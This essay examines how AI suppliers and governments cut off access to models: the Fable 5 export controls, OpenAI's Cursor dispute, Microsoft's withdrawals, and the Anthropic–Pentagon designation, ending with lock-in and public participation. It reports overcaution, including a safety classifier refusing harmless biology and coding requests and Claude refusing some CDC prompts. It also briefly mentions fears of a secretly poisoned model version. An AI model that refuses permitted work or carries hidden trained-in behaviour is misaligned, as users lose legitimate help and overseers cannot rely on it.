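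On 12 June, customers had no way to know how long the suspension would last, and this uncertainty was itself harmful because they could not tell whether to migrate or wait. The customer in the earlier example lost $50,000 for each day without service and needed 60 days and $2 million to move. It would have lost about $950,000 over the roughly 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. If it had started migrating on the first Monday, Fable 5 would have returned before the move was a third complete. If it had waited and the suspension had lasted a year, waiting would have cost more than migrating.

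Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Anthropic says its model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other. If so, defenders who used it had no equal substitute. On 26 June the government allowed some of them to use it again. Anthropic describes them as a set of US organisations, while *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* mentions only government organisations, which seems too narrow. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including foreign ones, when the controls ended. Between 26 June and the end of the controls, the government, rather than Anthropic, decided which defenders could use the model.

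The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide on 1 July. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer, because Anthropic had to restore access on each company's cloud separately.

The service had changed somewhat when Fable 5 returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notified the user. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users soon complained of refusals on basic biology questions and tighter limits on coding. A customer that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have had to test it again.

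### What the settlement required, and who could appeal

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic published four, which it described as a mixture of existing work and new proposals:

- Before releasing a model that advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated officials early access to the model and its safeguards.
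- It will quickly tell the government about significant ways round its safeguards and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publication.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for judging how serious a reported weakness is. The proposed criteria are how much new capability the weakness gives an attacker, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. The scale could make future decisions more predictable, since officials and developers would at least be arguing about the same criteria.

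The published commitments gave customers no notice period, right to be heard or other protection against another sudden suspension. In TechRadar's *Why governance and visibility are the real defense against AI sovereignty risks*, a security company's chief executive complained that Anthropic and the government had set the terms "largely behind closed doors". He has a commercial interest in customers worrying about such events, but his description is fair. The two sides announced the outcome after negotiations in which customers had no formal part.

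Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. It was preparing to go public, and Bove notes that investors would have worried about a government that could turn off its models at will. Customers depended on Anthropic, which in turn depended on the state's permission. OpenAI also had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July.

Anthropic had limited formal routes of appeal. Under the Commerce Department's export regulations, a person "directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action can appeal to the department's own under secretary, but the action normally stays in force during the appeal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for asking a US court to review an agency's actions. A company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded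 its legal powers, but those cases are harder to win than a dispute over whether the evidence justified the order.

Customers were in an even weaker position. A hospital would have struggled to show that an order addressed to Anthropic affected it directly enough to give it a right to appeal. It could complain to Anthropic, but Anthropic already agreed and could not lawfully restore the service.

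### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI that lets developers choose among models from several companies. OpenAI had supplied models for it for nearly four years when SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's.

On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners, and that 76 days was the longest notice it allowed. Cursor would keep access to existing models until then but receive no new ones.

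OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. OpenAI accused Twitter of breaking a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that xAI had used outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own. A supplier has good reason to avoid a partner with that record. But OpenAI also stood to benefit from making a rival's newly bought product less attractive, and the two companies' leaders had spent much of the year fighting each other in court.

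The alternatives that OpenAI offered developers also served its own business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) reports that developers could pay OpenAI directly and enter their own access key in Cursor, or install OpenAI's Codex assistant inside it. A personal key would not work with some Cursor features, including autocomplete and background agents, so developers who wanted OpenAI's models for those tasks would have had some reason to prefer Codex to Cursor's own tools.

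Cursor could probably have survived the loss, because its users could choose other models without leaving the program. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, who had an interest in reassuring users, put OpenAI's share at 5%. Engadget reports this as a share of customers, and Tom's Guide as a share of model traffic. Anthropic also promised more computing power to support its Claude models in Cursor.

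The cutoff did not happen. On 12 November, OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models will stay in the program, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. The deal also adds the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the advanced model OpenAI was preparing when it gave notice.

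OpenAI says the deal includes stronger protections over how SpaceX can use its models and their outputs. The companies have not published the details or, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, the financial terms. Clubic relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI, but neither company has confirmed them, so it is unclear which gave up more. The case shows that a supplier can reopen a contract by announcing a cutoff that it never carries out. Developers kept their existing models throughout, but those who relied on Cursor's own access to OpenAI seem to have waited until December for Astra.

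### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump signed an order imposing sanctions on the International Criminal Court, which had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and its former defence minister. The sanctions named the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, and prohibited Americans and American companies from providing him services. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

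Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disputed the wider claim that the company had cut off the court, saying it had at no point stopped or suspended services to the ICC. The company also acknowledged that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services". Both statements can be true if the court kept its service while Khan lost his. They don't make clear whether Microsoft disconnected him or the court did so under pressure from the sanctions. Either way, an American legal order affected the tools that an international prosecutor in the Netherlands used for his work.

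The service was email, but an official who used a rented AI model to search evidence could lose access in the same way. Khan could open a new mailbox quickly, but replacing a whole court's office software takes much longer. In October 2025, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the ICC planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package backed by the German government. The dispute also became a standard example in European arguments for rules against remote shutdown.

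Whether the sanctions were justified depends on the extent of the court's authority, which is disputed. The US government says the ICC has no authority over citizens of states that never joined it, including the United States and Israel. The court's supporters say it has jurisdiction over crimes committed in Palestine because Palestine is a member, and that the sanctions punish its officials for doing their jobs. A supplier can't resolve this dispute. If it continues to serve a sanctioned person, it risks prosecution at home. If it complies with the sanctions, its customers abroad learn that a foreign government can act against them through their software.

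### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Later that year, Microsoft withdrew services under its own rules. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review with an outside law firm. On 25 September Smith announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

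Microsoft said it had examined its own business records but not the customer's content, which its privacy commitments barred it from reading. Those records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands. A review that Microsoft announced in May had found no evidence that its technology was used to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft could see how much storage the customer was using, but it took journalists and their sources to reveal what was stored there.

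The withdrawal may have ended only Microsoft's part in the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article, and the newspaper's intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's other contracts with the Israeli military continued, and the company said its cybersecurity work in the region was not affected.

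### Was each withdrawal accountable?

The table applies the test of accountable control to each case. The holder of the power is whoever made the decision, even if another company carried it out.

| Case | Reasons | Outside review | Consequences for the holder | Usable exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | National security, with few details | Very limited | Little direct cost to the department | Good for most users, poor for Mythos partners |
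| OpenAI: Cursor | Detailed and public | Courts, for a breach of contract | Lost revenue and developers' goodwill | Good: other models, or a personal key |
| US government: ICC prosecutor | Public, but disputed | US courts, slowly | Few that the court could impose | Quick for one mailbox, slow for an institution |
| Microsoft: Israeli unit | Public, in outline | A law firm chosen by Microsoft | Pressure from staff, press and customers | Good: the unit moved its data |

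OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in its decision, yet Cursor received more notice and a fuller explanation than Anthropic's customers did. The Commerce Department may have had a better motive, but it gave those affected almost no way to challenge its decision. The motive for a decision therefore doesn't establish whether the decision-maker's power is accountable or whether it broke any rule.

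The same protections can shelter a customer who is doing harm. If Unit 8200 had been entitled to 76 days' notice and continued service during an appeal, it could have kept using Microsoft's cloud for the surveillance throughout. A provider that finds its model being used in a crime has the same reason to act at once. Someone with the power to restore the service can still review the decision soon afterwards. This would also have suited the Fable 5 case, where the government could have suspended the model on Friday and defended its evidence before an independent reviewer the following week, with the technical details kept confidential.

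Pettit's objection to unchecked power applies even where its use seems right. The Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded had no contract with Microsoft, no way to demand that it enforce its terms, and nowhere to appeal if it kept the service running. They benefited because journalists found out, employees protested and the company decided to act.

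## Who decides how a model may be used when a state depends on its supplier?

Microsoft restricted a military customer after journalists revealed what the customer was doing. Anthropic tried to set limits in advance, by contract with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for anything the law allowed, and Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. The dispute led to a presidential ban, a designation of the company as a security risk under two laws, and two federal court rulings that disagree on several points.

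### The contract and the two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. According to National Law Review, the company was the first developer of frontier models, the most capable kind, to deploy them on classified government networks. In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build AI into its work. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed account of what followed, drawn mostly from undisputed facts.

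The department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. It had looser rules than the commercial version, and its usage policy permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human deciding on each attack.

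Anthropic had few ways to enforce these limits. Once it had delivered a model to the department's systems, it could not see the requests, alter the model or shut it down. A monitor gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Anthropic could still decide how to train the next model and whether to supply it.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for a weapons task in which mistakes could kill people, and that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance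 that existing law was not written to address. A better model might resolve the first objection, but it would make the second more pressing because it would also be better at surveillance.

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's contracts for AI services, including those with other suppliers.

### The ultimatum and the orders

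Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without the limits.

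The two threats are hard to reconcile, because a product can hardly be both essential and too dangerous to use. The second threat suggests that the department depended on Claude more than Hegseth's remark about other vendors implied.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Hegseth's. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company doing business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a firm supplying food to army bases from using Claude to write its advertisements.

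Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March, and the company received notice the next day. The supporting analysis was a four-page memo in which Michael described Anthropic as an unacceptable national-security threat. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September, and extended the prohibition to contractors' work for the department.

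### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes that define a supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252, a defence procurement law, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law that applies across federal procurement, covers the risk that "any person" may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Jones Walker, a law firm, says challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February, before Judge Lin in California.

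Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that Section 3252 covers covert, hostile acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the department kept changing its reasons. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model, and the government eventually argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a new version. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

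The department had also skipped safeguards. Its regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had not given it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

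The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case continued. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a company "manipulates" a product when it trains a model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage".

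The courts seem to contradict each other about whether Anthropic could enforce its limits because they were discussing different stages. Lin was describing a model after delivery, when Anthropic could not alter it, and Katsas was describing the training that shapes it beforehand. Training can make a model refuse government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude rejected some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this. The department tests each new model before using it, which should reveal many such refusals, but tests can miss a refusal that occurs only in an unusual situation, and such situations are common in combat. This danger exists with any supplier's model, including Claude's replacements.

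The wording of the two statutes explains much of the disagreement. According to National Law Review, the D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive, but held that Section 4713 didn't require one. The courts also disagreed about the First Amendment, which the statutes' wording can't explain. Lin thought the department had punished Anthropic for its public statements, while Katsas thought it had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. The department kept negotiating after Anthropic had spoken out, and both courts relied partly on this. The D.C. Circuit took it as a sign that officials did not mind the company's views. Lin inferred that they were willing to make a deal quietly once they had made a public example of the company.

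Lin's explanation fits the orders of 27 February better. If the department only wanted software it could rely on, it had no need to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. A refusal to accept a contract term more plausibly explains the narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit reviewed. Each court may have been right about the measures it reviewed.

| Measure | Whom it restricted | What the courts did |
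|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | All federal agencies | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | All the military's business partners, in any work | Lin blocked it; the government conceded it had no basis in statute |
| Section 3252 designation | Suppliers to national-security systems | Lin struck it down |
| Section 4713 designation | The department, and contractors in their work for it | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1 |

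In her D.C. Circuit dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only hostile or deceptive acts. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being branded a national-security threat. A legal analysis in National Law Review suggests that, on that reading, a software company that can suspend an account for non-payment could "deny" the government access, and one that sends out updates could "manipulate" its product. Nearly every provider of rented AI can suspend accounts and send out updates.

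On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's argument that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance.

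### Replacing Claude

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The government's personnel office blocked it on 27 February, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it did not yet know everything that relied on Claude. The defence department had called Claude's maker a threat, but it could not simply switch the model off and gave itself six months. This is probably the best evidence of how much it depended on Claude.

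Contractors had to work out what the orders required of them. Trade associations told Lin's court that contracts had been terminated, work had been disrupted, and there was no clear guidance on products that already contained material made with Claude. Some of their members needed to re-engineer what they sold to the government. One Anthropic partner, whose contract with the company was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

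Lin's March injunction expressly left the department free to replace Claude with other suppliers by lawful means, and the Section 4713 designation remained in force throughout. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the department reaffirmed the designation on 3 June. But contractors still hadn't finished removing Claude after the 180 days ran out. In late September, lawyers writing in National Law Review expected further efforts to make them stop using it. It was unclear whether the ban covered a contractor's accounting software that ran on Claude, and the lawyers thought some firms might remove all Anthropic products to be safe. The legal exclusion could then have some of the effect of the wider boycott that Lin had struck down.

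The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" because reviewing Claude's uses system by system would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty. This suggests that a more careful migration would have been hard.

Lin's judgment cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency had begun deploying a newer Anthropic model, the Mythos model that preceded Mythos 5. The agency belongs to the defence department, which had ordered the removal of Anthropic's products a month earlier. White House officials were also discussing how to work with the company on Mythos. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. It also suggests that the government could more easily replace Claude for general work than do without a supplier that was ahead in a particular skill.

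OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. If officials followed Hegseth's January order, OpenAI's contract and any other new supplier's had to permit any lawful use. OpenAI and the department had apparently agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He also accused both of misleading the public. He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his verdict deserves some caution, but technical safeguards do differ from the commitment Anthropic wanted. A supplier can add safeguards against mistakes and misuse while still accepting that the customer may do anything lawful. Anthropic wanted the customer to promise not to do two particular things, even if they were lawful.

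The D.C. Circuit objected to restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude because they could stop a system from doing what the department wanted. A safety layer that blocks requests could do the same. So under Katsas's reading of "manipulate", OpenAI's safeguard might be as open to a designation as Anthropic's training if a future secretary came to distrust OpenAI.

### Who should set the limits?

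The department has a strong democratic argument. Voters choose a president, Congress passes laws and funds the military, and courts can hear complaints, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If they may forbid one lawful use today, another company's executives may forbid a different one tomorrow, perhaps because they dislike a particular war. If a government accepted every supplier's rules, each supplier would in effect make law without being elected. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

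It also has an argument from safety. Suppose a ship relies on a model to sort incoming missiles in a few seconds. If the model's training against autonomous weapons makes it stop and ask for a human decision, the crew may die. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models would shut down and cause operations to fail. Contractual limits create similar uncertainty because somebody has to interpret them. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander who needed an exception during a battle would have to phone the company for permission.

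Anthropic's case begins with the contract, under which its limits had applied openly from the start, before the department came to depend on Claude. While those limits were in force, the department granted the company a high security clearance and praised its product. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Builders of aircraft and lifts also state what their products cannot safely do, and nobody accuses them of seizing command. On this view, the department's ordinary remedy was to buy from another supplier. Instead, it threatened Anthropic's other business, using a power that Congress had created against saboteurs.

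The comparison with aircraft works for weapons but less well for surveillance. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", which is a moral position, not a safety rating. The department was right that a private company was making a judgement about public policy. But a company does that whenever it decides what to sell, and the Constitution does not oblige it to sell everything a government may lawfully use. The department's argument supports a right to refuse Anthropic's terms and leave. It gives much less support to punishing Anthropic for offering those terms, and even Thayer's version of the argument leaves a company free to decline the work.

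Neither side's power fully meets the test of accountable control. Anthropic gave detailed reasons for its limits, stood to lose the contract over them and offered the customer a way to leave, but nobody outside the company could review its judgement. The government gave little detail in its reasons, and courts could review them only after agencies and contractors had begun to drop Claude. Americans who might be surveilled had no part in the negotiations.

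### What a second supplier changed

Emerson's point that dependence runs both ways helps explain how the two sides could hurt each other. The department needed Claude for at least six months. Anthropic needed the contract much less, since it was worth at most $100 million a year on average. But the company estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of the government's power over Anthropic therefore came from their shared customers. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic would have forced those customers to choose between the two, and more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic in alarm. In Emerson's terms, the government was trying to win the dispute by taking away Anthropic's alternatives.

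It had limited success. The D.C. Circuit noted that investors reportedly valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion after the exclusion. Lin attributed the company's continued health to her injunction, which had kept the wider measures from taking effect. A smaller supplier might have failed before it could get an injunction.

Having several suppliers made the department less dependent on Anthropic, but it probably also weakened Anthropic's refusal as a check on the department. A sole supplier can stop a use by refusing it, whereas a buyer with several suppliers can take the work to any that agrees, so all of them must refuse. Suppose each supplier has an even chance of refusing some objectionable use, and they decide independently. One supplier would stop the use half the time, but four would stop it only one time in sixteen. Real suppliers don't decide independently, however. Shared professional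 standards could lead them all to refuse, or fear of losing government business could lead them all to agree.

But the check that disappeared was weaker than this suggests, because Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do. If officials had ignored the ban on mass surveillance, the company might never have found out unless the model refused or an insider told it. The clause still had some value, because an official could have cited it when objecting to an order, and breaking it would have exposed the department to a dispute. It could not reliably have prevented a determined government from doing what it wanted.

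A supplier's refusal can also warn the public, even when it doesn't stop the use the supplier objects to. Anthropic's refusal started a public argument about AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its lawsuit put months of private emails into a court file. Buying from several suppliers doesn't prevent such warnings, but punishing a supplier for refusing does more to discourage them. If the department had simply moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, the next company with a similar objection would have risked losing one contract. After the designation, it also risks its business with every contractor that works for the department. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies said that the government's actions would discourage open professional debate.

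Changing suppliers did not free the department from supplier power either. OpenAI trains its own models and could also build in behaviour that tests fail to detect. The department had conceded that this risk was not unique to Claude, and a clause permitting every lawful use gives it a right to complain about such behaviour but doesn't help it find any. The department did gain the ability to stop relying on a company it no longer trusted, which is useful but takes effect only as fast as it can move its systems.

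Supplier refusal is therefore a poor substitute for law, because it depends on which company is ahead, what its executives believe and how much revenue they will give up. Congress could restrict AI surveillance of Americans for every agency, whichever model it used. The department's "all lawful uses" clause would then not cover any use that Congress had forbidden. Until Congress acts, the clause lets the department use AI in the gaps that Amodei said existing law had left open.

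## How does lock-in weaken public participation and a customer's own oversight?

The Americans whom the Pentagon might have put under surveillance had no say in its contract with Anthropic. Public bodies often try to avoid such exclusion by consulting the people their decisions affect. Suppose the hospital sets up a patients' panel to discuss its triage tool, and the panel finds that the tool gives women with chest pain too low a priority. The board agrees and asks for a change. The vendor replies that the fault lies in the provider's model, which the vendor cannot change. Testing another model would take a year, and returning to manual triage would require the nurses the hospital dismissed.

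The panel's finding helps patients only if somebody can act on it by changing the tool, replacing it or switching it off. Lock-in makes all of these too expensive or too slow, so the board keeps the tool as it is. The panel still meets and the board still listens, but the hospital cannot act on the panel's conclusions, and the provider can ignore them.

In the earlier switching-cost example, switching cost the equivalent of $200,000 a year and the rival's service was worth $300,000 a year less. Suppose the rival's tool also treats women with chest pain correctly, and the board values that at $400,000 a year. If the board were choosing for the first time and both tools cost the same to install, it would pick the rival, because $400,000 outweighs the $300,000 difference. Once it has installed the other tool, it would switch only if it valued the patients' objection at more than $500,000 a year,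 so the same objection would fail.

### Being heard and sharing control

Sherry Arnstein had been the chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. She had seen many officials claim that residents were participating when residents could not change anything. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) defines participation as power and ranks eight forms of it by how much power citizens have over the result. The hospital examples below are invented.

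| Rung | Arnstein's group | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Managers appoint patients to a panel so that they can cite its support |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Patients who complain get a session on coping with long waits |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | A leaflet explains that AI ranks arrivals |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | A survey asks patients what they think of the tool |
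| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Two patients join the board, where managers can outvote them |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Managers and a patients' group must agree on changes to the tool |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Patients hold most seats on the committee that approves the tool |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | A patients' organisation runs the triage service |

Citizens share control only from the sixth rung of Arnstein's ladder upward. Below that, they may be heard, but officials decide. In Philadelphia, residents won five of the eleven seats on the Model Cities policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which paid for their own planners and organisers. The city could not submit a plan to its council until it had settled any disagreement with them. Arnstein found such arrangements in only about 15 of the first 75 cities in the programme, and all but one of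 those cities had shared power because angry residents demanded it.

Consultation can still be useful when officials are willing and able to act on what they hear. Local stores in Denver overcharged poor residents, so planners assumed the residents needed lessons in shopping. Residents explained that the stores gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

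Even where residents held most of the seats, federal law gave the elected city council a final veto. An AI provider has a similar power over the hospital, but doesn't have to face voters as the council does. Patients could hold every seat on the triage committee and still be unable to get a different model. The ladder doesn't capture this because it measures how citizens and officials divide the officials' power, and the hospital's managers have already lost some of theirs to the provider.

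*The urban right to AI* (2026) applies the ladder to AI. It places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports on the middle rungs, as tokenism, when they come without enforceable rights. It recommends stronger tools, including pause triggers, which are conditions for suspending a system. A pause trigger would suit the chest-pain problem well, but the hospital could use it only if it had another way to rank patients that night.

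More citizen control isn't always better. Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder oversimplified by treating citizens and officials as uniform blocs. She also took seriously complaints that community control can cost more, be less efficient and let opportunists take over. Patients might well prefer a triage tool that clinical trials show to be worse, and a hospital should not change its tool after every angry meeting. But lock-in doesn't favour expert judgement over popular opinion. If the hospital's own cardiologists had found the fault, they could have done no more about it than the panel could.

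### Choices made before anyone knows enough

Political theorists of technology have long observed that some decisions about machines last as long as laws. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argued that a community has by far the most choice when it first introduces a system, because it can still refuse it or settle design features that will later affect who has power. Afterwards, equipment, investment and habit fix those choices in place.

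One of his examples is a tomato-harvesting machine that University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. It cut costs by roughly five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner found no sign that anyone had planned this. By the time lawyers for farmworkers sued the university over its research, the industry had already reorganised around the machine.

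Another of Winner's cases resembles the hospital's more closely. In the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick's Chicago factory installed moulding machines that unskilled workers could operate. The castings were worse and cost more, and the factory abandoned the machines after three years. By then McCormick had used them to break the skilled moulders' union, as he had intended. The hospital had no such motive when it dismissed its triage nurses, but the effect on its choices is similar.

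Later scholars have disputed Winner's best-known story, about low bridges that kept buses off Long Island's parkways, but his general argument doesn't depend on it. He also observed that once people rely on a large system, the need to keep it running smoothly tends to crowd out moral and political reasons for changing it. British ministers made such a choice when they kept Palantir in the NHS because removing it would be too disruptive. Patients' safety can be a good reason to keep a supplier. But that reason gets stronger the more a service depends on the supplier, so a supplier benefits from making its removal dangerous.

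Consulting people earlier solves only part of the problem. As David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), society can easily change a technology while it is new but cannot yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, change has become expensive and slow. The patients' panel could have stopped the purchase of the triage tool, but nobody knew how the tool would rank women with chest pain. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that remain cheap to correct, so that mistakes discovered late do less damage. For the hospital, this would have meant keeping some triage nurses through the first years, even if the tool seemed to work.

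Public oversight is harder when many organisations share one model. Plantin and colleagues, in *Infrastructure Studies Meet Platform Studies in the Age of Google and Facebook* (2018), argued that some commercial platforms had taken on the characteristics of infrastructure, the kind of shared service that governments often provide or regulate in the public interest. AI models seem to be following the same path. One model may rank patients, answer tenants' letters and summarise court files for thousands of organisations. If a patients' panel at one hospital asked for a change to the model, even a provider that wanted to comply would have to consider how the change would affect its other customers.

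### How much power do participatory AI projects give?

Some AI developers do involve the public in design. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) examined 80 research papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. They classified each project by why it involved people, who those people were, what they could influence and how they took part.

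All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Only eight involved them to shape the system's scope and purpose, and eight let them influence the model, for instance its objective or the threshold at which it classifies a case. In 74 projects the leaders chose the participants, and only 18 projects reported engaging the same people more than once. One interviewee admitted that by "participatory" they often meant two hours.

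None of the 80 projects let participants reject AI altogether. Delgado and colleagues point out that this is partly an effect of the sample, because they had searched for AI projects. If a community had talked a research team out of using AI, the team would probably not have written a paper that the search could find.

The interviewees mostly blamed deadlines, funding and managers' priorities for the limits on participation, and the study did not examine supplier lock-in. Its findings therefore suggest that participants have little power even when a team is building something new and could still change it. Freeing the hospital from its provider would give its managers more choices, but they might make those choices without involving anyone else.

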